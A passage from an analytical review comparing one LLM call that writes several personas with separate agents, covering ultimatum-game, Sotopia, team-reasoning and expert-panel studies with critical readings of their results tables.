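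Both results can be explained without an extra penalty for pairing two greedy personas, although ten games are too few to rule one out. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 45%. GPT-3.5's results also don't fit the explanation, because its one-call version did best when both players were greedy.

The totals contain one hint of interference between the personas. In the one-call version, 18 or 19 of GPT-4's proposers had incomplete strategies (the published tables differ by one). Only 14 games with a greedy proposer failed, and only one game with a faulty strategy passed, so at most 15 of the incomplete strategies belonged to greedy proposers. At least three fair proposers therefore had incomplete strategies when GPT-4 wrote them alongside a greedy receiver, compared with at most one alongside a fair receiver. The greedy persona may have disturbed the fair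 one, or a fair proposer may need a more complicated plan against a greedy receiver because refusals are more likely. With so few games, the difference could also be chance.

Overload is a better candidate explanation than a clash of personas, because it could leave both strategies incomplete whatever the personas are. It would also explain the perfect score for two fair players, because "always offer half" is already a complete plan, while a greedy proposer needs a rule for each response. It explains the receivers less well, since demanding at least $0.60 takes no more words than demanding at least $0.40.

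None of the four conditions used a single call to write only the greedy proposer's strategy, which would have tested this directly. If that strategy had also had gaps, the second player could not have been the cause.

### The agents also had more steps

The agents' extra calls also gave them more room to plan. In their logs, the agents consider several strategies before choosing one or combining a few. In the published example of a one-call game, the fair proposer's strategy is just to offer half and never change. The fair proposer agent in the matching example also opens with half, but it considers lowering its offer to $0.40 if the receiver keeps accepting, and does so in the last two rounds. This planning takes extra text, so the comparison did not hold the token budget equal. Some later comparisons on other tasks do.

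Sreedhar, Cai and colleagues (2025) describe a similar system in *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs*. Each agent observes what has happened, stores it in memory with a score for its importance, makes plans, decides whether to continue with its current plan, and then acts. A single call has no such loop, but one model could go through the same steps for both players in a shared conversation, writing and checking one strategy before starting the next. If that closed the gap, the benefit would come from planning in stages rather than from having separate agents.

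The same study does show that separate contexts can keep players distinct even when they run on the same weights. In a game where four GPT-4o-mini agents decided how much to pay into a common pot, two had read sentences about unity, such as "we are family", and two had read sentences about making a profit. The first pair contributed about 65% of their money and the second about 30%. The agents were not always realistic, however. Making contributions public raises them by about six percentage points among people, but it raised the agents' contributions by about 25 points, from about 35% to 60%. The study had no version in which a single model call played all four players, so we don't know whether that would have kept them equally distinct.

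### What a greedy receiver should accept

The standard for greedy receivers was strict. Accepting exactly half counted as out of character, although a player who simply wants money has good reason to take half. In a one-round game, a receiver who is self-interested in the economist's sense should accept any positive offer. Over five rounds, it makes sense to hold out for more at first, and the strategy that Sreedhar and Chilton give as an example of a failure does this. It rejects offers below $0.40, gradually lowers its demands and accepts any positive amount in the last round. This may be too soft for a greedy character, but it is a reasonable way to earn money.

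The completeness rule raises a similar problem. It counts a strategy as incomplete for not saying that a proposer whose low offer has just succeeded will repeat it, though most readers would assume this. The score therefore partly measures how much the model spelled out. Both rules applied equally to the one-call and two-agent versions, so they can't have produced the gap on their own. But some of the gap may reflect longer explanations and a different reading of "greedy" rather than better play.

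The models' default behaviour may also matter. According to *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024), GPT-4 without a persona refuses ultimatum offers less often than people do, while GPT-3.5 refuses more often, except when the offer is zero. This fits the one-call results, in which 60% of GPT-4's receivers had strategies that matched their personas, compared with 80% of GPT-3.5's. When GPT-4 writes a greedy receiver who settles for $0.40, the cause may be its general readiness to accept offers, with little effect from writing the proposer in the same output.

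If greed is the difficulty, greedy players should also fall short when a separate agent plays each one. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) ran 2,700 ultimatum games between separate agents on six models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Each agent was greedy, fair or selfless, and each game ended with the first accepted offer or after five rounds. Two fair agents reached a deal in every game on all six models. Greedy proposers chose a strategy labelled greedy for their opening offer in 896 of 899 games, but on average they ended up with only 60% to 64% of the money, less than the 70% or more that the researchers had expected.

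That expectation was for opening offers, and proposers naturally give some ground while bargaining, so the shortfall looks larger than it is. But the greedy agents' opening offers were also further from their norm than the fair agents' were. Yadav and colleagues suspect that training models to be cooperative makes them hold back when they play extreme characters, though they did not compare the models with versions without this training. The agents chose the right kind of strategy but played it too mildly, even with a private context.

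Yadav and colleagues also varied how the agents reasoned before acting, which bears on whether extra planning explains the earlier gap. When accepting offers, agents that reasoned about both their own aims and the other player's came closest to the expected behaviour, and agents that did not reason explicitly were furthest from it. But for opening offers, agents with no explicit reasoning did better than those told to think step by step. Most of these differences did not hold up in a statistical analysis that accounted for dependence between games. Extra reasoning therefore does not reliably fix a weakly played persona.

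### When the persona and the payoffs disagree

Separate contexts may protect an agent from other agents' persona prompts, but its own prompt still affects its choices. Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026), in *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, measured this effect in four small downloadable models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Four agents running on the same model played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose between two actions, such as polluting or producing cleanly, without seeing the others' choices.

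The researchers wrote 53 scenarios with a payoff for each player under all 16 combinations of choices. They checked whether the agents' choices formed a Nash equilibrium, a combination in which no player could gain by changing only their own choice. In 41 scenarios, the environmentally friendly choices formed an equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium was for everyone to make the environmentally harmful choice. In one of those 12, the industrialist earned at least 9.5 points by polluting and at most 3 by producing cleanly, whatever the others did.

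The agents played with or without a persona, and either saw the payoffs or had to infer them from a story. The table gives the percentage of games that reached an equilibrium when the payoffs were visible.

| Model | Harmful equilibrium: persona | Harmful equilibrium: no persona | Green equilibrium: persona | Green equilibrium: no persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0 | 90.0 | 74.6 | 16.6 |
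| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 65.0 | 97.6 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0 | 99.5 | 93.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 0 | 90.2 | 50.2 |

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas suppress behaviour that follows the payoffs. In the harmful scenarios, the effect is very large for the two Qwen models. But all four models reached the green equilibrium less often without personas. If removing the personas simply freed the agents to follow their incentives, they should have reached it more often. The personas may have helped there because the characters' stated concerns favoured the same actions as the payoffs.

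The comparison also changed more than the persona. Agents without a persona were told to choose based on the payoffs and, according to the appendix, to reason about Nash equilibria. Some of the difference may come from that instruction. The industrialist's persona described someone who balances profits against public scrutiny and worries that scandals could bring harsh regulation, which gives the agent a reason to produce cleanly that may not be in the payoff table.

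A score of zero is also possible when some agents follow their payoffs, because all four choices have to fit the equilibrium. An activist who campaigns in character prevents the harmful equilibrium even if the industrialist pollutes. In one published example, a Qwen2.5-7B industrialist with a persona chose to pollute after considering the payoffs. When payoffs were visible and the agents had personas, none of the games in the harmful scenarios ended with all four making the green choice, so the agents must have made a mix of choices.

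The wording of the persona prompts also affected the outcome. Across seven versions, the same scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 different outcomes, depending on the model. One version told agents to maximise their payoff and use the persona only for style, which could have helped separate the effect of the character from that of the instruction. But the published comparison pools all seven versions, so it does not show whether this instruction was enough to make the agents pursue their payoffs again.

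## Conversations with secrets: one author against two agents

Hidden information can be a reason to separate personas even if they don't interfere with each other. Two people haggling over a chair don't know each other's target price, but a model that writes both sides knows both prices and can use them while playing each character perfectly well. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters in an early study of GPT-3.5 and Mixtral-8x7B, both far behind current models. On the study's main measure, a single model writing both characters beat two separate agents, but separate agents did better in the ultimatum game.

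### Characters with private goals

The scenes come from Sotopia, an environment that Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built to test social skills. It has 40 characters, each with an occupation, a personality and a secret, and 90 scenarios, such as selling a car or asking a partner to stop texting during a video call. Each character has a private goal. Strangers know nothing about each other, acquaintances know some public facts, and friends know everything except each other's secrets and goals. The characters take turns to speak, gesture, act, do nothing or leave, for at most 20 turns.

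With five pairs of characters per scenario, there are 450 scenes. Zhou and colleagues ran 450 simulations for each model in each of three modes:

- SCRIPT: one model call sees both characters' profiles and goals and writes the whole scene.
- AGENTS: each character has its own calls and doesn't know the other's goal.
- MINDREADERS: each character has its own calls, but both agents can see the other's goal and secrets.

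MINDREADERS makes it possible to split the difference between one author and two agents into two parts:

SCRIPT − AGENTS = (MINDREADERS − AGENTS) + (SCRIPT − MINDREADERS)

The first bracket shows the effect of hidden information, because both modes use two agents. The second covers everything else that changes when one call writes the scene, including the instructions and no longer having to wait for replies.

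In the published example prompts, the modes differ less than their names suggest. The AGENTS prompt already includes the other character's background and secret, and hides only the goal. The MINDREADERS prompt includes that goal too, but still describes the agent's own goal as visible only to itself, so neither agent is informed that its partner can see its goal.

### Goals, believability and naturalness

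GPT-4 rated each character from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goal. The last column gives the share of the gap between AGENTS and SCRIPT that disappears when the agents can see each other's information.

| Model | AGENTS | MINDREADERS | SCRIPT | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 6.95 | 7.45 | 8.44 | 34% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.49 | 8.30 | 8.40 | 89% |

Hidden information explains about a third of the gap for GPT-3.5 and most of it for Mixtral. When the characters had names but no background, it explained 47% for GPT-3.5 and 61% for Mixtral, so the split depends on the set-up.

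If personas interfered with each other, two agents with all the information should be better at achieving the characters' goals than one author with the same information. They did slightly worse with Mixtral and clearly worse with GPT-3.5. However, a character can achieve its goal while acting out of character, so GPT-4's believability ratings are more relevant, because they include whether a character's actions fit its personality and values. GPT-3.5 scored 9.35 out of 10 in both AGENTS and SCRIPT, while Mixtral scored 9.26 in AGENTS and 9.35 in SCRIPT. Having one author write both characters therefore did not make them noticeably less believable. This is weak evidence against interference, because scores so close to the maximum leave little room for a difference.

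Human raters also preferred the scripts, by a statistically significant margin. Nine graduate students compared pairs of dialogues and chose the one that sounded more like a natural interaction between two people in that situation. The scripts probably won in part because the agents talked too much. In one scene, Naomi has been driving for five hours and wants Lena to take over, but Lena wants to rest. In the script, Naomi yawns and Lena notices. The agents explain their feelings in long, polite sentences and repeat what the other has just said.

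Hidden information doesn't seem to cause this, because the MINDREADERS dialogues, which averaged about 28 words per turn with GPT-3.5, were similar to the AGENTS ones. Detailed instructions and examples of casual speech made GPT-4's agents sound more natural in almost all cases, but did not work reliably for other models.

### A mutual friend and an antique chair

The effect of hidden information depends on whether the characters want the same thing. In one group of cooperative scenes, two strangers at a party try to find out whether they have a friend in common. In the published example, Donovan and Benjamin each know five people, and only Jacob is on both lists. If Donovan names his friends in random order, he has a one in five chance of starting with Jacob and reaches him on the third try on average.

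In the script, Donovan asks whether Benjamin knows Jacob. Across these scenes, the shared name first came up 13% of the way through the scripts and 39% of the way through the AGENTS conversations. MINDREADERS scored about as well as SCRIPT, and both did significantly better than AGENTS. This is unsurprising, because an agent that can see both lists already has the answer and no reason to withhold it.

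Bargaining is different. In one scene, a seller offers an antique chair for $100 on his patio. The buyer's goal is to get it for $80, and the seller's goal is to get $90. No price fully satisfies both, so at least one of them has to give way. The following versions are invented, but they show what each mode allows:

- In AGENTS mode, the buyer offers $70 and the seller asks for $95. Neither knows that their targets are only $10 apart. The buyer may decide that the seller is unreasonable and leave.
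- In MINDREADERS mode, the buyer knows that the seller wants $90, and the seller knows that the buyer wants $80. They can no longer misjudge the gap, but each still has a reason to wait for the other to move.
- In SCRIPT mode, the author sees both targets and has the characters agree on $85. Neither needs to persuade the other, because the same model decides what one offers and what the other accepts.

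The bargaining results are consistent with this. MINDREADERS scored significantly lower than SCRIPT, so knowing the other side's target was not enough to match SCRIPT's score. The scripts ended in a sale 94% of the time, compared with 30% for the AGENTS conversations.

Some of that difference may come from the instructions. The agents are instructed to try their best to achieve their own character's goal, and are told they may leave if they lose patience. The single author is instructed to write a scene based on the characters' goals, and its prompt mentions leaving only as a possible action. A single author might write more failed negotiations if the prompt made clear they were acceptable.

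### What agents learn from scripts

Since the scripts scored well and sounded natural, Zhou and colleagues tested whether agents could learn from them. They had GPT-3.5 write 1,252 scripts for new scenarios and trained another copy of GPT-3.5 on them. Given one character's goal and the conversation so far, the model learned to produce that character's next line. The trained model then played in AGENTS mode, without seeing the other character's goal.

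The average goal score rose from 6.95 to 7.93, about two thirds of the way to SCRIPT's score. The trained agents also used only about 15 words per turn, and raters no longer found them significantly less natural than the scripts. But the higher goal score doesn't mean they had become much better at finding things out or negotiating.

The trained agents barely improved in the mutual-friend scenes. They had learned from the scripts to mention a name early and confidently, but the model that wrote the scripts had access to the right name and the agents did not. In one conversation, Donovan asks about Chris and then Demetrius, neither of whom Benjamin knows.

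In the bargaining scenes, the score rose a lot, and the share of conversations that ended in a sale went from 30% to 93%. Zhou and colleagues think the agents had mostly learned to be agreeable. An agent can reach a deal every time by accepting any offer, so a high sale rate is not good evidence of bargaining skill.

### Why the higher score can mean a worse simulation

It may not matter that the author knows everything if the purpose is to write an enjoyable story or a sample dialogue, but it matters a great deal if researchers want to learn how two strangers would behave. They can't learn how long real strangers would take to find the right friend from a script in which Donovan guesses immediately, or how often real negotiations fail from one in which the chair always sells.

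The goal score doesn't penalise either problem. It counts a sale at $85 as at least a partial success for both sides and a buyer who walks away as a failure. But if $80 is really the most the buyer can pay and $90 the least the seller can accept, walking away is the right decision.

Separate agents avoid the problem of impossible knowledge, but their behaviour may still be unrealistic. Zhou and colleagues did not measure how often people would agree on a price in these scenes, so a 30% sale rate could be just as unrealistic as 94%. Li and Tao argue more broadly that researchers usually check whether simulated people stay in role and sound plausible, while a scientific simulation also needs to reproduce how people make decisions.

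This also helps reconcile the results with those of Sreedhar and Chilton, who scored how closely the players matched their personas and human play, not how well they achieved their goals. A greedy receiver who settled for $0.40 counted as a failure in their study, but in Sotopia a quick compromise like this could earn both characters a good score. A single author's tendency to make characters agree could therefore lower its score in one study and raise it in the other. That tendency would not explain the incomplete strategies in the ultimatum game.

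The two studies also hid different information. The ultimatum game hid only the other player's personality, and knowing it doesn't solve the game. The mutual-friend scenes hid a list that contains the answer, so a single author gains much more from seeing everything.

It isn't always clear whether a study used one author or two agents. Zhou and colleagues had to read the code of Smallville, the simulated town whose software Sreedhar and Chilton adapted, to find out how its inhabitants talk to each other. An early version had one model write both sides of a conversation. Zhou and colleagues recommend that every such study state what each agent can see.

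### When a team has to pool its facts

People also do worse when each has only part of the information, so a drop in performance can be realistic. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) compared human groups with groups of GPT-4.1 agents on three tasks of this kind. In one, four people must choose where to go in an emergency. The facts they share make a hill look like a poor choice. Each also knows one further fact, for instance that a dam is about to release water towards the bridge on another route. Together, the facts show that the hill is the right choice.

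| Percentage correct | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Split facts, before discussion | 12.5 | 0.8 |
| Split facts, after discussion | 38.5 | 23.3 |
| Everyone has all the facts | 60.4 | 73.3 |

Discussion closed 54% of the gap between the first and last rows for people, but only 31% for GPT-4.1. The agents used a complete set of facts better than people did, but they were worse at assembling those facts. Across 65 tasks and 15 models, teams with split facts were right 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The agents did not know that others had different information, and they tended to settle on what they all knew instead of asking.

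*TeamGym* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, October 2026) provides newer evidence from realistic problems based on contracts, financial reports, medical records and software. Each problem has a small set of facts that are together enough to reach the right answer, and every one of them is needed. The study tested eight models in three conditions. In the first, one model had all the facts. In the second, each agent in a team had one fact, and a coordinator questioned the agents one at a time before deciding. In the third, the agents had to find their facts in longer documents.

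Splitting the facts across a team lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points on average, and having to find them in documents lowered it by another 19.9. These losses come from spreading information across contexts, and they include any failures that arise when a coordinator has to ask for it. They are not evidence that separate agents play personas badly, because these agents share a goal and have brief job descriptions rather than conflicting personalities.

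One problem asks for the ratio of digital customers to revenue in three divisions of CVS Health, an American healthcare company. One agent has the number of customers, and three others each have one division's revenue. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the coordinator obtained all four numbers with its first four questions and calculated the ratios correctly. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the coordinator sent 15 questions and received only empty replies. Haiku 4.5 solved the problem easily when it had all the numbers itself.

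The loss from splitting the facts varies by model and task. GPT-5.5, the strongest model in most of these tests, lost less than seven points in seven of the twelve collections of problems, and nothing in two of them, so good communication can recover almost everything on some tasks. But it lost 31 points on medical records and 41 on questions about large programs.

### How much communication recovers

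In the legal problems, a single model with all the facts succeeded 75.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a team with the same facts divided among its agents. The team's success rate was therefore about two thirds of the single model's. Park and colleagues had checked that no agent could work out the answer from its own information, so the team's successes depended on communication, apart from lucky guesses. Formatting problems accounted for some of the gap, which fell from 25.5 to 20.5 percentage points when only runs with a valid final answer were counted.

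Longer messages sometimes help. When GPT-5.5 agents had to find their facts in legal documents, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens increased their success rate from 55.3% to 78.6%. Nearly all of this gain came from problems about civil rights lawsuits, where the rate rose from about 38% to 79%. Results on commercial contracts barely changed, presumably because the relevant facts already fit in a short message. Raising the limit to 256 tokens brought no further gain.

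The coordinator's questions can matter as much as the length of the answers. In a test with two Qwen3 models on financial problems, one agent held all but one of the necessary facts. The coordinator often asked about only one of the facts this agent held, and the agent answered only that question. When the researchers replaced the specific questions with "It is your turn to contribute", the success rate rose from 37.3% to 64.1%.

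Agents with nothing useful to add can also make a team perform worse. In a set of tax problems, some agents had long documents but none of the necessary facts. The researchers tested the team with and without these agents' messages, keeping the useful messages identical. The team succeeded in 21.2% of cases when the final decision-maker read everyone's messages, and in 68.9% when the uninformative agents' messages were removed.

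Separate contexts might still help if they let each agent read only part of the material. GPT-5.5 teams that divided up the documents solved 46 of 60 financial problems, while a single GPT-5.5 call that read all of them solved 33. But in 18 of its 27 failures, the single call produced no usable answer. Without those cases, its success rate was about 79%, slightly above the teams' 77%. On the tax problems, the single call did better outright, with 40.0% against 22.2%.

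Training can improve teamwork when the agents practise with information that is really hidden from them. Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on financial problems whose facts were split among the agents, and rewarded only the quality of the final answer. On 40 new problems with teams of four, the model's average score rose from 25.5% to 40.8%. In the run they examined most closely, the share of these problems in which every agent spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%, although the reward did not depend on this. The share of necessary facts that the agents mentioned did not measurably increase on these problems, but the teams reached a final decision more often, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

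## A physicist and a mathematician in one call or in three

Agents that hold different facts can benefit from sharing them. A physicist agent and a mathematician agent that run on the same weights and read the same exam question have less to exchange, because the model could in principle write either agent's answer. If the team still beats a single call, the advantage must come from the roles or from the extra steps.

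In an early test on GPT-3.5, *CoMM* (Chen, Han and Zhang, 2024) compared a team of three agents with a single instance that had to play all three roles from the same prompt text. The single instance did worse every time. Without worked examples, it also did worse than GPT-3.5 with no roles at all.

### Three roles and a slip about light

In the physics test, the first call plays a physicist, with a prompt that lists fields such as mechanics and thermodynamics. The second plays a mathematician and reads the physicist's answer before writing its own. The third plays a summariser, reads both answers and gives the final one. Each call has its own context, but every agent's instructions describe the whole team, and the later agents see the earlier reasoning in full.

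In one example, a laser shines through two slits and makes bright fringes 1.0 mm apart on a screen, and the question is how far apart they will be if the frequency doubles. Doubling the frequency halves the wavelength, and the gap is proportional to the wavelength, so the answer is 0.5 mm. The physicist states the right formula and notes that the wavelength halves, but concludes that the gap grows to 2.0 mm. The mathematician works through the same formula in symbols and gets 0.5 mm. Chen and colleagues present this as one agent supplying the physics knowledge and the other the calculation. But the physicist only got a simple proportion wrong, and a second physicist might have caught that too.

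The other test uses moral scenarios. Each question describes two actions, such as encouraging a politician to sleep with one's husband, and asks which are clearly wrong. Without worked examples, one agent breaks the task into parts, another solves the parts and a third summarises. With examples, one agent reasons step by step and another compares what would happen if the person acted or did not. These roles are stages or methods of work, not characters with different knowledge like the physicist and mathematician, so this half of the study provides little evidence about whether expert personas interfere with each other.

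### The same prompts in one instance

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The step-by-step prompt asks one model call to reason before answering and assigns no role.

| Test | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | All roles in one instance | Separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral scenarios, no examples | 38.65 | 45.58 | 27.71 | 52.17 |
| Moral scenarios, with examples | 38.21 | 64.92 | 42.68 | 65.03 |
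| College physics, no examples | 44.12 | 50.00 | 42.16 | 54.90 |
| College physics, with examples | 48.04 | 56.86 | 56.86 | 64.71 |

Both tests come from MMLU, and *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) lists 102 questions for college physics and 895 for moral scenarios. On physics without examples, the single instance therefore got 43 questions right, the plain prompt 45 and the separate agents 56. There is no real difference between the first two scores. A rough test that treats the scores as independent gives p = 0.07 for the gap between one instance and three agents, and p = 0.25 for the smaller gap with examples.

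On moral scenarios, the drop is far too large to be chance, but the single instance's score of 27.7% is barely above the 27.3% that a program would get by always choosing the most common answer letter. GPT-3.5 could do much better than that with a plain prompt. The combined prompt seems to have disrupted how the model answered these questions, just as a bland assistant persona pushed Llama-3.1-8B below chance on social science. Blurring the two roles together should not by itself have removed nearly all of the model's ability to answer them.

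With worked examples, the single instance beat the plain prompt on both tests, so combining roles was not generally harmful. On moral scenarios, the separate agents' lead over the step-by-step prompt also shrank to one question, with 582 right answers against 581.

### Does switching roles confuse the model?

Chen and colleagues suggest that a single instance tends to stay consistent with itself, and that switching roles confuses it. The first claim is plausible, because an instance that writes as the mathematician right after writing as the physicist may simply continue the physicist's argument. A separate mathematician agent also reads that argument, but as a colleague's message rather than its own earlier words.

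Consistency alone can't explain the physics score, however. If the model had stuck to the physicist's answers, the single instance should have done about as well as a lone physicist, who got 48 questions right, but it got 43. Some further confusion would have to explain the five-question gap, unless it is noise.

Chen and colleagues left out an obvious control, a single instance that solves the problem, checks the solution and summarises, with no role names. If it did just as badly, the cause would be the long, multi-part task and not the roles. They also did not hold the amount of text equal or measure whether the mathematician agreed with the physicist more often in the single instance than in separate ones. They describe the control they did run as the same prompt text in one instance, which could mean either a single reply containing every part or a shared conversation with three replies.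 A model could fail at the first and do well at the second.

When the separate physicist and mathematician discussed each problem twice instead of once, their score fell from 56 to 46 without examples and from 66 to 57 with them. After two rounds, the team without examples answered only three more questions correctly than the single instance, and fewer than the step-by-step prompt. Chen and colleagues used one round for physics and two for moral scenarios, the settings that scored higher on the same test questions. If they chose the settings for that reason, the main comparison overstates the team's performance.

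### A second expertise or a second answer

Chen and colleagues also varied who was on the physics team. The table converts their percentages into right answers out of 102.

| Who answers | No examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no role | 51 | 58 |
| One physicist | 48 | 45 |
| One mathematician | 43 | 60 |
| Two physicists | 48 | 52 |
| Two mathematicians | 54 | 61 |
| Physicist and mathematician | 56 | 66 |

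Without examples, adding a second mathematician to the first raised the score by 11 questions, and replacing one of the two with a physicist raised it by two more. Most of the gain over a single mathematician therefore came from a second answer of the same kind. Adding a second physicist to the first did not raise the score, but adding a mathematician raised it by eight. The mixed pair scored best in both columns, though its lead over two mathematicians is small enough to be due to chance.

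A lone physicist never beat the step-by-step prompt, which fits the finding that telling a model to be an expert in the subject being tested rarely helps on knowledge tests. With examples, the lone mathematician got 15 more physics questions right than the lone physicist. The role names may have had little to do with this, because the two experts saw the same example questions with different solutions. The physicist's solutions explain the reasoning in ordinary prose, while the mathematician's define variables and write out equations. The mixed team could draw on both kinds of solution, so its lead in the column with examples may come from the examples themselves.

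Including a team without roles would have made the comparison much clearer. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) describes a method like this, in which one model attempts a problem several times, then reads all its attempts and writes an improved solution. If two role-free attempts and a summary had also got about 56 physics questions right, expertise would not be needed to explain the team's score.

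### A near-repeat with a smaller gap

*Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Multi-Path Collaborative Reactive and Reflection agents* (He, Zou and colleagues, 2025) repeats much of this design on the same version of GPT-3.5. One agent proposes an answer, a second reviews it, and a summariser combines the outputs of several such pairs. The two agents either collaborate or debate, and have either the same or different expertise. In the control, one instance of the model switches between the roles within a single dialogue.

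Separate instances did better in 11 of 12 comparisons, but only by one to seven percentage points. In the remaining comparison, which used two debaters with the same expertise and worked examples, the single instance scored almost two points higher. The single instance also scored far above the plain prompt. On physics without examples, it scored at least 78%, compared with 40% for the plain prompt, so playing several roles in one conversation did not harm performance as Chen and colleagues had found.

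Giving collaborating agents different expertise hardly changed their average score across all the tests, which was 75.9% when their fields differed and 75.2% when they shared one. On moral scenarios without examples, agents with the same expertise scored almost ten points higher.

These results call for some caution because the best physics score without examples was 89%, which is very high for GPT-3.5 and 34 points above what the team in Chen et al. scored with the same model on the same questions. The results still mildly support separate contexts, since they consistently point in that direction. He et al. attribute the loss to switching between roles, but they did not test a version without roles either.

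### One model that invents its own panel

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing the Emergent Cognitive Synergy in Large Language Models*, took the opposite approach and deliberately put all the personas into one output. Their method, Solo Performance Prompting, has three steps:

1. The model names the participants it needs for the task, always including an "AI Assistant" as leader.
2. The other participants offer knowledge and advice from their own points of view.
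3. The leader drafts a solution, asks the others for criticism and revises until they are satisfied.

The prompt contains two worked examples. In one, a maths expert checks attempts to make 24 from four numbers. In the other, a poet, a computer scientist and a ten-year-old help write a poem about quantum computers, and the ten-year-old objects to the word "perplex". The prompt is the same for every task.

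Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on three tasks. The first is to write a short story that includes the answers to five or ten trivia questions, and the score is the share of questions whose correct answer appears in the story. In the second, based on the word game Codenames, the model gives a one-word hint for some target words, then uses only that hint to find them in a longer list. The third is a set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The table gives the scores in per cent.

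| Prompt | Story, 5 questions | Story, 10 questions | Codenames | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 74.6 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 57.7 |
| Step by step | 67.1 | 68.5 | 72.7 | 65.8 |
| Draft, criticise, revise | 73.9 | 76.9 | 64.6 | 60.0 |
| Several personas | 79.9 | 84.7 | 79.0 | 68.3 |

The personas' lead over the plain prompt was larger with ten trivia questions than with five. If personas in one output interfered with each other's knowledge, stories that need facts from many fields should have been affected most. In one case, a persona called "Jay Chou Fan" correctly named the last song on the Taiwanese singer's second album, and the leader used it in a story that also needed facts about other subjects.

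The model may not have needed such specific personas. Wang and colleagues report that a version with only the AI Assistant and a nameless "Expert" did clearly worse, averaging 72.9% on the five-question stories. But when the prompt opened with a standard line about being an AI assistant that helps people find information, this version stopped before writing the story in 18 of 100 cases, as if waiting for a reply. Without that line, it never stopped early and scored 79.6%, compared with 79.8% for the specific personas and 73.6% for the plain prompt. With ten questions, the nameless expert still achieved about 60% of the specific personas' gain over the plain prompt.

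Much of the benefit may therefore come from the procedure, in which the advice step makes the model recall the answers before it starts the story. The step-by-step prompt asked only for a plan, and Wang and colleagues did not test simply telling the model to answer every question first. They say it remains unclear how much a persona adds to a model's knowledge of a field.

The method depended heavily on the strength of the model. It brought no comparable benefit on GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-13B, and Llama-2 often listed the participants and then stopped. Another possible explanation for the poor single-instance scores in *CoMM*, which also used GPT-3.5, is that the model was too weak to follow a script with several speakers. It is easier to judge what newer models lose by switching roles, if anything, when a team and a single model follow the same workflow.

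*Agent-Centric Projection of Prompting Techniques and Implications for Synthetic Training Data* (2025) points out that Wang and colleagues did not compare their panel with separate agents. It conjectures that a single model can recover at least part of a team's advantage by writing out the team's conversation. The GPT-4 results are consistent with this conjecture but don't test it.

### Teams with the right and the wrong specialists

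In *Towards Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems for Collaborative Expertise Delegation*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more systematically whether a team's expertise should match the task. They built teams of three specialists in mathematics, finance, medicine or law, all running on the same 7-billion-parameter model. The legal team had a contract specialist, a litigation strategist and a compliance auditor. The agents answered in turn, each reading the previous agent's full reply and only the final answers of earlier agents. Every team answered questions from four MMLU-Pro subjects. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

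| Subject | Maths team | Finance team | Medical team | Legal team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 78.0 | 76.3 | 76.3 | 76.4 |
| Business | 65.4 | 64.3 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Health | 28.9 | 26.8 | 30.4 | 26.1 |
| Law | 18.3 | 19.2 | 18.5 | 20.8 |

The matching team beat the runner-up by about 1.5 points in each of three subjects and lost to the mathematicians in business. On average, it scored about two points more than the mismatched teams. The big single-persona study found a gap of only 0.4 points between matching and unrelated experts. The gap may be larger here because all three agents share the mismatch and read each other's replies. It is still smaller than one would expect if personas shut off other fields, and a team of mathematicians came second on health questions.

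Xu and colleagues conclude that matching helps most with contextual reasoning (applying expert knowledge to a particular case) and little with factual recall or mathematics. Their results support this only weakly. They count health and law as contextual and the other two subjects as mathematical, so no subject in the table represents recall. The contrast with mathematics also depends on relative gains. A lead of 1.6 points is 8.3% of the runner-up's score in law but 2.1% in maths, because scores in law are much lower.

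They also compared specialists in different branches of a field with agents assigned the jobs of solver, critic and coordinator. The specialists did slightly better in most cases, and their replies varied more. Some of that variety comes from the prompt, which told each agent to name its profession in its first words and to use the terminology of its field.

The study did not include a team without roles, so it can show that one expertise is better than another but not whether assigning expertise helps at all. *One Model, Many Minds* makes part of that comparison, for single calls. Across seven roles and five tests, a role prompt raised the average score of Llama-3.1-8B from 65.9% to 66.6% and that of Qwen3-8B from 69.7% to 69.8%. The best of four multi-agent systems reached 69.3% with Llama and 72.4% with Qwen.

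The same paper then blends roles inside a single call. The system learns a set of steering vectors, starting from directions that correspond to the seven roles. For each question, a small added network picks a few of them and applies their weighted sum. This scored 69.3% and 71.5%, close to the best multi-agent system, with about a twentieth of the tokens. However, the blend had the benefit of training, and after training a vector may no longer represent a doctor or a logician. So the result shows that a single call can match a team on these tests, but not that it can contain several distinct experts.

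### Do different roles give different advice?

A panel of advisers is useful only if its members disagree for good reasons. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can reconcile such disagreements in *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* In each of 13 invented business scenarios, a model must consider the views of the heads of finance, technology, operations and marketing, then move money between the company's divisions. One model call handles all four perspectives and the final decision.

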